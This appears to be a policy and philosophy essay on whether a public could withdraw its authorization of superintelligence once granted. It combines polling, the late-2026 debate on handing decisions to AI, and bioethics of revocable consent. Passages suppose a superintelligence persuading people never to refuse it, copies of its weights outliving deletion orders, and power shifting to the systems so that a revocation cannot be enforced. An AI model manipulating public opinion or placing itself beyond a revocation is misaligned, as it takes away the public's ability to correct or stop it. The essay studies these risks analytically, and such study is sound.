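# Revoking Democratic Consent to Superintelligence After Deployment

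## What it would mean to authorize superintelligence and to withdraw the authorization

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technology, published its short *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". It has since gathered 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The first signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call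 for a Prohibition*, the institute's launch release).

Both conditions are for lifting the ban, and the statement has no provision for reinstating it. The signatories have not jointly stated what should happen if the public gives its buy-in, superintelligence is built, and the public then changes its mind. Whether the public could withdraw its agreement at that point is partly a practical question about machines and institutions. It is also a question about consent, since an agreement that nobody can ever withdraw may not count as consent. Providing only for lifting the ban would make sense if a refusal were easier to reverse than an approval, but the statement contains no argument about this. Prince Harry, one of the signatories, came close to making that argument when he commented for the launch that "there is no second chance."

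Some supporters of the one-sentence statement never meant it to settle everything. The blogger thezvi, who signed it, took it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* as a declaration of principle that, under present conditions, nobody should be free to take a step with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence, though ordinary AI work would continue. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who has since joined OpenAI, objected that any real policy behind the statement would look much less attractive than the statement itself. He would have said nothing about a demand never to build superintelligence, but he could not see how research would proceed under the condition "until proven safe". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". That is a fair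 defense of vague principles, but a legislature that sets the working age too low can raise it the following year, and it is far from clear that a mistaken approval of superintelligence would be as easy to correct.

### The poll published with the statement

The institute released a national survey at the same time, which the polling firm Bryson Gillette reported in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm surveyed 2,000 adults online from September 29 to October 5, 2025, weighted the sample to match the US population, and gave a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. The description included examples, such as out-planning human organizations and designing better AI, and a note that proponents expect enormous benefits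 while critics warn of extreme risks.

The firm classed 64% of respondents as "not bought in" to superhuman AI. This group combines the 30% of all respondents who wanted nobody ever to develop the technology with the remaining 34% or so, who would allow it only once it is confirmed to be safe and controllable. Another 16% were "bought in", meaning they favored development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and 16% fell in between.

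The 5% that campaigners often quote as support for "the status quo" counts only respondents who chose development "as quickly as possible" in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute equates that answer with the present course of fast, unregulated development. Tegmark went further in the launch release, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That 95% includes people who were content with normal business processes and people who were ambivalent or unsure.

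The 64% does not measure agreement with the statement either, although thezvi and others read it that way. Respondents who answered "never" would presumably keep the ban even if scientists agreed and the public bought in. The rest accepted something like the safety condition, but the firm reported no question about whether public approval should also be required, or about withdrawing approval once given. The closest it came was a list of risks, in which 66% of respondents rated AI becoming impossible to control as a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 64% said the same of systems improving beyond human intervention. Many Americans therefore seem to worry about losing the ability to intervene, but these answers do not show that they would agree to superhuman AI only if they could later withdraw their approval.

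A survey like this is useful evidence of how a vote might go, but it is not an authorization. An authorization is a public decision, made by vote, law or another recognized procedure, that permits people to build or use superintelligence. The respondents answered individually, about a hypothetical, after reading a few paragraphs of briefing, and no company gained or lost permission when the firm published the results. The sample also came from one country, whereas the statement has no national limit. The phrase "strong public buy-in" specifies no threshold or procedure, so if opinion swung in favor, a developer could present a favorable poll as the public's agreement. That poll would not authorize superintelligence, just as the 2025 poll did not prohibit it.

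Consultations run by companies fall short for a different reason. Anthropic once worked with a nonprofit to convene about 1,000 Americans to revise the written principles behind its Claude models. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) objects that the company was free to ignore the result, and that it asked people how they would adjust the technology but never whether it should exist. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) comes closer to a public decision by proposing a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly is made up of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who study a question together before they decide on it. Its verdict would amount to an authorization only if governments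 and companies recognized it, and a later verdict withdrawing that authorization would need the same recognition.

Ball told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that government in a democratic society is "sort of meant to be reactive", in that the people have an impulse and the government responds. On this view, asking the public to approve superintelligence before it exists gets the order wrong. But a reactive government must still be able to act when the public responds to superintelligence. Ball's position therefore depends on a workable power to withdraw authorization at least as much as the statement does.

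### Revocation, reversal and what a permission covers

Revocation means withdrawing a permission, while reversal means undoing the effects of what people did under it. A city that revokes a demolition permit halfway through the job can save the half of the building still standing, but it cannot reverse the destruction of the rest. Much of the disagreement about superintelligence comes from one side talking about revocation while the other is talking about reversal.

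A permission or a ban also needs to specify where superintelligence begins, and the institute has used more than one definition. The statement refers to AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, while in the launch release Hardin defined superintelligence as AI capable of outperforming all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. A system could meet Hardin's definition well before it met the statement's. This report uses the statement's definition.

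Understanding what a public would be permitting requires a few technical terms. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called model weights, that determine how it responds to any input. Developers produce the weights through training, in which a program repeatedly runs the model on huge quantities of text and other data, scores the results and slightly adjusts the numbers, often for months. Running the finished model is a separate activity, in which someone loads the weights onto suitable chips and enters a question or task, and the chips calculate a response. Both activities need compute, meaning the processing capacity of specialized chips, with the data centers and electricity behind them. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of compute. Running a single copy takes far less, though serving millions of users requires a lot in total. The weights are an ordinary computer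 file, so anyone who has them can make copies that work as well as the original.

A public that had second thoughts would have to specify what it was withdrawing. It might withdraw permission for further development, which would end the training of stronger systems but let existing ones keep running. The 2025 statement covers only development. The public might instead withdraw permission to operate existing systems, which would mean stopping models from running in the developers' data centers and wherever else copies had ended up. Or it might withdraw its acceptance of changes already made, such as firms reorganized around superintelligence, laws redrafted on its advice, or weapons and medicines it had helped to invent. People who ask for this last kind of revocation usually want the changes reversed too, but they may not get that, because switching off every model would still leave the inventions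 in the world and the money where it had gone.

To withdraw any of these, a public needs a recognized right to do so, set out in a constitution, statute or license that officials and companies accept as binding. It also needs the practical power to enforce that right, because revocation is effective only if the system actually stops or changes. If operators abroad can ignore the order, the authorization has been revoked only in law. Finally, the public needs a tolerable state to return to. If hospitals and power grids had come to run on superintelligence and few people could still do the work without it, the public could have both the legal right and a working off switch but be unable to bear the consequences of using them.

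People who expect authorization to be irreversible usually suspect one or more of three obstacles. Infrastructure may become difficult or impossible to remove as other things come to depend on it. Knowledge may spread through copied model weights and engineers' know-how. Power may shift to the systems' owners, or to the systems themselves, until the public can no longer enforce a withdrawal. Refusing authorization also has drawbacks. In the 2025 poll, 58% of respondents rated ending disease, aging and death as a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and anyone who dies during a long refusal would not benefit from a later approval.

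### Where matters stood in December 2026

No electorate has voted on superintelligence, though legislators have drafted bills and companies have briefly paused some of their work. In November 2026, people in the industry were arguing about a related question, whether humans should hand decisions over to AI at all.

In an October lecture at Harvard, Ball, by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will inevitably replace humans as the driving force in society. He argued that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He pointed out that believers in the consensus would have predicted far more joblessness by now than there is. But he conceded that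 he might be wrong, and that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" might have to go. OpenAI published a version of the lecture on November 18 as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note from Ball that the views were his own. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but he thought nobody could now stop superintelligence from arriving and could see no other outcome once it did. This is one anonymous remark, though the writer, Ruxandra Teslo, found the attitude common in San Francisco.

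On November 25, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that a common view inside Anthropic is that humanity should surrender some decision-making to superintelligent systems, citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Proponents reason from cases like self-driving cars that if AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, perhaps even unethical. Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February Amodei had favored handing decisions to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and in a 2024 essay he had sketched one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. He had also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they decided worse.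 Rival executives had publicly opposed a handover. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei answered the same day in a long post on X. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and wrote that his essays had constantly stressed "the need for AI to be governed by legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished governing from performing tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, quotes him as saying that handing governance to AI would be "a terrible idea". His view was "mixed" on AI that drives a car, designs a cancer drug or writes software from start to finish, because such automation could save many lives. He accepted that society might need to slow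 or stop some deployments to give people time to adapt to job losses, and to limit AI that builds its own successors. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he compared the issue to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority decided faster, speed would not justify giving up self-determination.

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, sided with Amodei on the slogans. Axios stood by its report on AI and free will.

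The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that the post did not address Amodei's earlier remarks. Most of those remarks fit the distinction he drew, since a safety-critical decision in a car or a clinic can count as a task. His remark about an economy in which AI systems allocate resources fits it badly, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. However, Amodei had described that economy only as one possibility and had added that the allocation could be based on human values.

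His distinction also leaves a difficulty for revocation. A public could keep every formal power of government, including the right to withdraw a permission, but voters might not know what to withdraw if the systems that do the work grew too complicated for anyone to oversee. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has described a similar fear, that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

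Lovely's reply to Amodei raised a more basic objection than the rival executives had: "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance." Lovely argued that a legitimate democratic process would begin with whether to build the technology at all, a choice Amodei had already made for everyone else. Lovely asked whether any public would choose, in a citizens' assembly or a referendum on the scale of Brexit, to let AI systems improve themselves. It is true that nobody voted, but the 2025 poll only partly supports the prediction that nobody would. Few Americans supported superhuman AI on current terms, but about a third would have allowed it once they had confirmation that it was safe and controllable.

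Lovely's other complaint was about timing. In February Amodei had said that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's principles, but that he would not arrange this now "because the legislative process is so slow". In September he told CBS that some form of joint oversight by elected governments might be the right direction, and described it as "the work of years". Yet he has also written that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2027. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) starts from this mismatch, observing that AI can go from an amusing toy to that country of geniuses in the several years Congress may take to act. He was writing about passing the first laws on AI, but a legislature that wanted to withdraw a permission would move at the same speed, and the systems it wanted to stop would already be running.

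## Whether consent between individuals has to be revocable

Even if a legislature did act in time, the developers could answer that the public had already agreed. The strength of that answer depends on how long an agreement binds whoever gave it, which philosophers have studied mainly in dealings between two people. A patient who signs a consent form on Monday may refuse the injection on Tuesday. This rule is familiar but harder to explain. The explanation matters for superintelligence because a reason that depends on having a body, for instance, might not apply to a decision by voters.

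### Why a refusal now outweighs an earlier agreement

*Fickle consent* (Dougherty, 2013) gives two cases in which someone withdraws consent and the other person must respect it. In the first, Alfred has long wanted an earring and arranges for a friend to pierce his ear, but he loses his nerve that morning and cancels. The friend knows that Alfred always loses his nerve at the crucial moment and will later say the piercing would have been fine. It would still be wrong for the friend to pierce his ear. In the second, Bethany lets an acquaintance cross her lawn, then withdraws permission because she wrongly suspects him of stealing her garden gnome. He has to walk around the lawn until she changes her mind, even though he can prove his innocence.

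People might have treated consent like a promise, which binds the person who made it even if she later says she takes it back. Dougherty sets out to explain a principle called Present Dissent, which holds that others must respect a person's refusal now even if she agreed earlier. Her earlier consent cannot override this duty, though something weightier can. For example, a man running from a violent mob may cross someone's lawn even if the owner refuses.

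The principle has two limits. First, the refusal must be well-formed, meaning the person must be in a suitable state of mind when she refuses. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens sing without steering toward them. If the song drives him mad, the sailors may ignore his order to untie him. Dougherty thinks it plausible that a surgeon may likewise continue if a patient agrees to an operation without anesthetic and then begs for it to stop.

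The philosopher Andy Egan made this condition harder to apply by inventing the Subtle Sirens. Their song leaves Odysseus calm and rational but changes what he wants, so that he would rather stay and listen than go home to his wife and son. Dougherty thinks that sailors who keep him tied up are "effectively kidnapping him", but in a casual show of hands at a philosophy conference in 2013, the audience voted 27 to 10 that they may keep him bound. A vote of 37 philosophers is weak evidence, but it suggests that many people would let an earlier decision stand if they thought an outside influence had changed the person's mind.

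Both sides of a dispute about superintelligence could exploit that. If the public turned against the technology, developers could say people were panicking after an accident. If the public still approved, opponents could say people had been taken in by the system, since a superintelligence would presumably be very good at persuasion. Present Dissent protects people from having their refusal ignored, but it doesn't help those whom a persuasive system has kept from ever wanting to refuse.

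The other limit on revoking consent is a binding contract. A landlord who has signed a non-cancelable lease cannot evict the tenant at will, and an employer may have to give reasonable notice before ending an employee's access to company property.

### The case for the rule

The natural explanation of Present Dissent is that Alfred has autonomy over his own body. Dougherty objects that this assumes what it should explain. Alfred made the appointment himself, so a friend who went ahead would also be acting on Alfred's decision, though an earlier one. People who keep promises or carry out plans let their earlier decisions govern them, and nobody thinks they lose their autonomy by doing so.

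Another explanation is that a person is a series of stages, each with its own moral standing. Yesterday's Alfred could then not consent for today's Alfred, just as Bethany could not. This explains the rule, but its other implications are unacceptable. A tattoo artist would wrong any customer who later regretted the tattoo, because her later self never agreed to it. Promises would also bind no one, because yesterday's Alfred could not commit today's Alfred to anything.

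Dougherty instead considers the effects of the rule as a whole, much as some philosophers explain promises by the benefits of a general practice of keeping them. The main rival is a rule called Initial Consent, under which a person's first well-formed consent prevails over anything she says later. Present Dissent lets people act on what they learn after agreeing, including about their own values, while Initial Consent lets them guard against losing their nerve and lets others rely on their consent when making plans. People can work around either rule, which narrows the difference. Under Initial Consent, a careful person could agree only on condition that she still wants the thing when the time comes. Under Present Dissent, a nervous person can promise not to withdraw, or promise to mow an enemy's lawn for a year if he does. Breaking such a promise is wrong, but others must still respect the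 refusal.

The rules also differ in the consequences of mistakes. Someone who fails to bind herself may miss a useful operation. Someone who carelessly gives permanent permission may find that an embittered former lover can walk into his home whenever he likes, and the harm is usually worse when the permission concerns a person's body. Dougherty thinks this favors Present Dissent but may not be decisive, and so adds an argument about evidence. It is easier to find out whether someone consents now than whether she consented last week, because one can ask her and see whether she is in her right mind, whereas memories of an earlier conversation fade and conflict. Under Initial Consent, a man accused of rape could defend himself by claiming to remember a single unconditional yes.

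The exception for contracts fits this explanation. Written terms remove most of the doubt about what someone agreed to. A fixed commitment also makes sense when the other party relies on it heavily and the person who made it has little to lose. People are much less willing to enforce contracts that give up someone's personal freedom far in advance, such as indentured servitude.

Only part of this case applies to a public decision about superintelligence. The argument from evidence is weak there, because a statute or referendum leaves an exact record, and what the public thinks now is harder to establish than what it decided then. The argument from mistakes is stronger. Voters would learn a great deal about superintelligence by living with it, and a mistaken permanent permission could harm them far more than an intruder in the house would. Yet Dougherty also assumes that people seldom lose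 anything important because they cannot bind themselves, and supports this by noting that few patients suffer from being free to back out of surgery. Someone who hopes that superintelligence will cure a fatal disease could fairly doubt that this holds here, particularly if developers will not invest without a secure permission. That doubt is a reason to make the permission stable, perhaps by requiring a long notice period, but it is far from a reason to make it permanent.

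### A push off a cliff

In a video that went viral in 2013, Jessica stands at the edge of a canyon, about to take a hundred-meter rope swing. She says she no longer wants to jump and repeatedly tells her boyfriend, Clayton, not to push her. He assures her that he won't, then pushes her. Jessica later told an interviewer that she had instructed him earlier that day to push her if she could not jump, and that she was glad he did. Sun (2025) argues in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?* that Clayton wronged her anyway.

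Sun argues that a refusal can count even when the person isn't calm. Someone may agree to sex knowing that she will be afraid, then become too afraid and say no. A partner who carries on commits rape, and the depth of her fear only makes it worse. For similar reasons, Sun thinks the surgeon operating without anesthetic has to stop. The standard for giving consent should be high and the standard for withdrawing it low, because acting on someone's body without consent is a serious wrong, while holding back after they have consented usually isn't.

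Overriding someone's refusal wrongs them even if they are grateful later. A surgeon who reshapes a nose against the patient's instructions has wronged the patient, even if the patient loves the result. A developer who overrode public opposition, expecting people to be thankful later, would wrong them in the same way.

Sun's argument from informed consent begins by noting that people have more at stake when they cannot revoke their consent, just as a shopper takes more care over a sweater she cannot return. Jessica could learn everything about canyon swinging from videos and friends and still not know how she would feel at the edge. Sun compares this to agreeing to wear a particular dress, unaltered, to a gala a year from now. By then, the wearer may have gained weight, become pregnant or stopped liking the style. People cannot know their future selves well enough to sign away the power to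 change their minds. Jessica's earlier consent was still valid until she withdrew it.

This argument applies quite directly to superintelligence. Even if voters learned everything about the system from perfect safety tests, they would not know what they themselves would value after ten years of living with it.

Sun thinks lack of information is only part of the problem. She also argues from bodily integrity, by which she means the body's role as the point where a person's experience meets the rest of the world. Suicidal thoughts might lead a woman to beg her family not to commit her to a hospital, even though she had earlier told them to do so, against her will if necessary, if she ever became suicidal. If they commit her, they follow her considered wishes, and Sun accepts that they do the right thing overall. But they feel something close to guilt, and Sun thinks the feeling is apt because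 the woman's pleas were a real attempt to protect herself and they overrode them. If consent protected only autonomy, her calm earlier decision would settle the matter and they would have nothing to feel guilty about. Similarly, a person with dementia who once signed a request for euthanasia but now wants to live has a claim that her earlier signature cannot cancel.

Sun limits her conclusion to high-stakes consent concerning the body. She accepts that consent over property can be irrevocable, as with gifts, and doubts that any one theory covers both kinds. Authorizing superintelligence is high-stakes, but it is not consent to touch anyone's body. Her argument from bodily integrity does not extend to a community's control over its own life, because it relies on how people feel when someone threatens their bodies, and an electorate has no such feeling. Bodily integrity would matter if doctors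 used superintelligence to treat people, but then each patient would need to consent separately, whatever the voters had decided.

### Can research volunteers give up the right to quit?

Medical research has explicit rules about withdrawal. *The evolution of withdrawal* (Melham, Moraia and colleagues, 2014) recounts that they were once much narrower. The Nuremberg Code, which followed the trials of Nazi doctors, let subjects end an experiment if they reached a physical or mental state in which continuing seemed impossible. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki later gave subjects a right to withdraw at any time without reprisal, and most codes now include a similar right.

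In *Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research* (2008), Chwang argues that volunteers may sometimes waive their right to withdraw. He imagines a trial of a safe drug that raises oxygen levels in the blood. Each volunteer takes the drug and wears a clip on one finger for five minutes. The drug is so expensive that the researcher cannot afford to lose a single reading, so she will not run the trial unless the volunteers agree beforehand to keep the clip on. Chwang sees nothing wrong with that agreement.

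Holding a volunteer to a waiver of the right to withdraw may look like coercion, but Chwang thinks it looks that way only if we ignore the earlier agreement. If enforcing such agreements were wrong, nobody could sell goods today for payment tomorrow. He also denies that people are freer when they cannot waive a right, because the ban takes away their right to decide which rights to trade away. If autonomy is unimportant, it is unclear why volunteers should be able to withdraw at all, and any importance it has is also a reason to let them give up that ability. This is a good argument against banning every waiver. However, Chwang claims only that waivers are sometimes permissible, and his best example lasts five minutes, so the argument gives less support to a sweeping waiver.

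McConnell (2010), in *The Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research*, argues instead that research participants cannot give up their right to withdraw. McConnell notes that even a volunteer who has completed a survey may have developed moral objections to the study and not want to be complicit in it. This reason does not depend on bodily harm, so voters could have it too. Some might come to believe that operating a superintelligence was wrong, even if it had never harmed them.

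McConnell was also answering a 2007 article by Monique Spillman and Robert Sade about trials of animal-to-human transplants. They wanted to deny participants the right to withdraw from lifelong health surveillance, which exists because an infection from the donor animal could spread to other people. This is probably the best example of a lifelong waiver, but it commits patients to being monitored for the protection of others. Applied to superintelligence, it would support making developers accept permanent oversight, but not making the public accept the system permanently.

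Schaefer and Wertheimer (2010), in *The Right to Withdraw from Research*, set aside the question of moral rights and consider whether institutions should guarantee withdrawal without penalty. They do not think that consent has to continue throughout every kind of arrangement. If a furniture maker agrees to build 500 beds for a new hotel and to pay a penalty for late delivery, the penalty is legitimate even if fear of it is all that keeps him working. Research therefore needs a special justification, and they offer five reasons:

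- Researchers know far more about the risks than volunteers do.
- Volunteers cannot predict how burdensome taking part will be.
- Researchers can recruit extra people in case some leave, but volunteers have no way to spread their own risk.
- Research often involves invading the body.
- The public trusts research more when subjects are free to leave.

Four of these apply to superintelligence at least as well as to medical trials. Developers know more about their systems than voters do, nobody can predict what life with superintelligence would be like, a developer can spread its risk over several products while a society has no backup, and trust matters in both cases. Bodily integrity is mostly irrelevant here, but Schaefer and Wertheimer say that none of the five is strictly necessary. This makes their account a better guide to public decisions than Sun's argument from the body. They also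 admit that the right to withdraw may slow the development of new treatments, and they leave open whether volunteers should ever be able to waive it.

In one of their hypothetical cases, patients receive an experimental treatment and then have to fill in questionnaires for a year, without which the study is worthless. Schaefer and Wertheimer find it sensible to let patients agree to a financial penalty, such as losing a deposit, if they drop out after the last treatment. A public could make a similar compromise with developers by promising to compensate them if it withdrew its authorization. That would protect the developers' investment and leave the public able to withdraw, as long as the compensation was not so large that no government could pay it.

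### Samples and cells already handed over

Withdrawal is hardest when the volunteer has given something that others can keep using. Biobanks store blood, tissue and health records for use in many later studies. Donors rarely know which studies these will be, so Melham and colleagues describe consent to a biobank as consent to "a regime of governance", meaning the rules and committees that decide who may use the material. A donor who withdraws can stop new studies from using her data, but she cannot retrieve data already shared with outside researchers, who may have merged it into larger datasets, or remove it from published results.

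Biobanks handle withdrawal in different ways. UK Biobank offers donors three options: no further contact, no further access to their medical records, or no further use of their samples and data. It warns that even under the third option, it may be unable to trace every sample it has sent out. HUNT, a Norwegian biobank, deletes the data and destroys the samples of anyone who withdraws. But it lets ongoing projects keep what they already have, with the donor's identity removed, so that its research partners can rely on finishing their work.

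Stem cells are a more extreme case. *Reconceptualizing the right to withdraw in stem cell research* (2026) points out that researchers can grow a stem cell line indefinitely, send it around the world and turn it into many derivatives. Laboratories the donor has never heard of can therefore use one donation for decades, much as copies of model weights could outlast any order to delete the original. In *The Continuity Trap in Data Science Health Research*, Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) warn reviewers against treating an old consent form as proof that a new use is still justified. They regard the justification as a relationship that can lapse even while every document remains valid. An old vote for superintelligence would deserve the same suspicion if the systems in use had become very different from those the voters had in mind.

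Some of these limits come from law. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can withdraw consent to the processing of their data. But consent is only one of several legal grounds for processing, as GA4GH's *Withdrawing consent to data processing under the GDPR* explains, and an institution may ask for it for ethical reasons while relying on another ground. Kaaya (2025), in *The Ethics of Informed Consent in Open Science*, shows that if a biobank relies on the public interest, a donor's withdrawal from the research does not stop it from processing her data. Kaaya also found that consent documents could leave donors with mistaken beliefs about what withdrawal would achieve, and a companion article, *Right to withdraw consent from biobank research* (2025), is subtitled "A weak right wrapped in empty promises?" Similarly, a public could repeal its authorization and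 then learn that the operators had been relying all along on a defense contract or a property right.

Some people see no problem in these limits. Schaefer and Wertheimer doubt that the right to withdraw extends to samples and data a volunteer has already given, which they compare to hair left on a barber's floor that people no longer think of as part of themselves. Helgesson and Johnsson (2005), in *The right to withdraw consent to research on biobank samples*, support a right to withdraw but would let participants waive it in certain cases. *Cancer patient perceptions on the ethical and legal issues related to biobanking* (2013) reports that 62.6% of the patients surveyed wanted to be able to withdraw at any time, but also cites a survey of 600 Egyptian patients in which only 28.8% believed in a right to withdraw their blood samples.

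Biobanks therefore show that people can validly agree to something they cannot fully take back, provided they know this beforehand. The parallel with superintelligence is only partial. Stored cells do little to the donor, apart from some risk to her privacy, so it is reasonable to tell her that withdrawal covers only future uses. A superintelligence that kept running after the public withdrew its permission would still be acting on the people who had refused it.

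### Irrevocable consent and irreversible acts

Consent to an irreversible act can still be revocable. A surgeon who amputates a leg cannot put it back, but the operation is legitimate if the patient agreed to it and was free to change her mind until it began. Once it is over, she may regret it, but she has no permission left to withdraw. The same is true of a tattoo that the customer grows to hate. Consent is irrevocable when a person agrees that their later dissent will not count, even if the act is trivial and reversible, like wearing a clip on one finger.

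Irreversibility alone does not make consent void. Chwang, who uses amputation and blood transfusion as examples, concludes that an irreversible decision needs stronger proof that the person really wants it. So people who argue that a public can never validly authorize superintelligence because its effects are permanent are mistaken, or at least need a further reason. Their opponents sometimes wrongly infer that, because a public may accept permanent effects, its permission lasts forever.

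Chwang notes that for some drugs a partial course of treatment is worse than none, because it encourages resistance, and that a patient who changes her mind halfway through an operation may be safer if the surgeon closes the wound before stopping. In such cases, withdrawing consent would normally mean that treatment stops as soon as it is safe. Operators of a superintelligence could similarly argue for shutting down a hospital system gradually, but the public would need some way to check that they were shutting it down.

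### Surgery, gift, contract or subjection

Authorizing superintelligence would resemble consenting to surgery if the public were approving one event with lasting results. Building the first system might be such an event, since nobody could undo the knowledge that it was possible. Given very good information, voters could validly accept that, and they could not later claim that their approval was void. But once surgery is over, the patient is in charge of her life again. A superintelligence would keep operating, and the public could still refuse each further year of operation.

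If authorization were a gift, the public might have no claim to get back money, land or data that a government gave to developers. But even if the public gave away everything it had contributed to superintelligence, it would keep its authority over how people used it. In the same way, someone who is given a car is not entitled to drive it on the sidewalk, and lawmakers can lower the speed limit after he receives it.

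Developers would probably prefer to treat authorization as a contract, since they would have spent enormous sums in reliance on it. Hospitals and businesses would rely on it too. But a fixed commitment makes less sense here than in other contracts, because the public would have a great deal to lose if it could not leave. Courts also seldom force people to do what they promised in a contract. Schaefer and Wertheimer note that US law ordinarily requires someone who breaks a contract to pay compensation instead, though Chwang points to sales of land as an exception. Under a contract, developers could reasonably ask for a fixed term, a notice period and payment for early termination, but they could not claim a right to operate superintelligence indefinitely against the public's will.

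The remaining possibility is that authorization would place people under a power they could not later remove. The usual argument against such consent comes from John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* that nobody may sell himself into slavery. In Chwang's summary, society protects people's freedom to choose, and a choice that gives up all future freedom defeats the purpose of that protection. Locke and Rousseau had also argued against self-enslavement, with political authority in mind.

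Mill's argument persuades only people who respect choices for the sake of freedom. If choices deserved respect merely because they tend to make people better off, a lifetime of service to a wise and generous master could be a fair bargain, and so could permanent rule by a benevolent AI. Yet most legal systems don't let people make such bargains, even in milder forms. Schaefer and Wertheimer observe that US society does not enforce slavery contracts or let couples waive the right to sue for divorce as a condition of marriage. They trace both rules to a concern for keeping people autonomous. Divorce is the more instructive comparison because the law lets either spouse leave even though a marriage can have irreversible effects, such as children, and many people depend on its lasting.

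The objection would also hold if the master were kind. Philosophers use the term non-domination to mean not being subject to a power one cannot check. A slave lacks it even if his master never mistreats him. People living under a superintelligence they could not stop would lack it too, however well the system treated them.

How far Mill's argument applies depends on how much freedom people would give up, and for how long. Chwang points out that a research volunteer who waives the right to withdraw loses only a few freedoms for a limited time, as an employee does during working hours. He accepts that an experiment that controlled most of a person's life until death would be close to slavery. A superintelligence that only designed drugs would take very little freedom from anyone, even if nobody could ever switch it off. One that also ran the courts, the army and the elections would leave people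 with hardly any decisions it couldn't overrule.

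## Whether a people can give away authority for good

A patient who refuses an injection decides only for herself, but when an electorate authorizes something, the majority also decides for the people who voted against it. The electorate also changes as voters die, children grow up and immigrants arrive, so within a few decades most of the people living under the permission would have had no say in it.

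Majority rule needs a justification even for a temporary permission. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau asked what right a hundred people who want a master have to vote on behalf of ten who don't. He answered that majority rule is itself an agreement, which everyone must have accepted at least once. Hardly any real state began with a unanimous vote, so defenders of majority rule usually rely on weaker arguments. One is that if every citizen had a veto, one person could block any law. Another is that people who lose a vote can hope to win the next one. Someone who opposes a tax, for example, can pay it and campaign for its repeal. But if nobody could withdraw an authorization of superintelligence, those who voted against it could not hope to reverse it in a later vote.

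Rousseau also denied that parents can give away their children's freedom. A father may arrange for a young child's safety and welfare, but he can't hand the child over to someone irrevocably and without conditions. Each generation must therefore be able to accept or reject an absolute government, and a government that people can reject is no longer absolute. This argument counts against placing people not yet born under a power they will have no means of refusing. It doesn't rule out every decision with lasting effects, since parents choose a child's first language and governments build dams, usually without wronging anyone.

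Rousseau was writing about a single state, but a superintelligence built in one country could change life everywhere. People abroad would have no vote on whether to authorize it or withdraw that authorization.

### How firmly a people can bind itself

Thomas Hobbes thought that a people could give up its authority for good, or very nearly. He published *Leviathan* in 1651, after the English Civil War. In the chapter *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, he imagines people agreeing with one another to accept whatever ruler the majority chooses. Each promises the others to treat the ruler's acts as his own, even if he voted for somebody else. A majority that later changed its mind could not lawfully depose the ruler, because any citizen who disagreed could hold the others to their promise. The people also could not accuse the ruler of breaking a bargain, since the ruler had promised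 them nothing. Hobbes adds that even if the ruler had made a bargain with them, nobody would have the standing to judge whether he had broken it, and the two sides would go back to fighting.

In *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, Hobbes writes that subjects owe obedience only as long as the ruler can protect them. If the ruler were a superintelligence, people could withdraw their obedience only once it was too weak to defend them. His argument assumes that the only alternative to a ruler nobody can remove is civil war. But voters in democracies now replace governments every few years, and courts settle disputes about what governments may do, usually without fighting.

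Developers could make little use of Hobbes. A government that licenses a company to run superintelligence is still the sovereign, and Hobbes holds that if a sovereign grants a liberty that leaves it unable to protect its people, the grant is void unless the sovereign has openly renounced its power. He also warns that promises are only "words and breath" without force behind them, so a government weaker than the company or its system could revoke the license legally but could not enforce the revocation.

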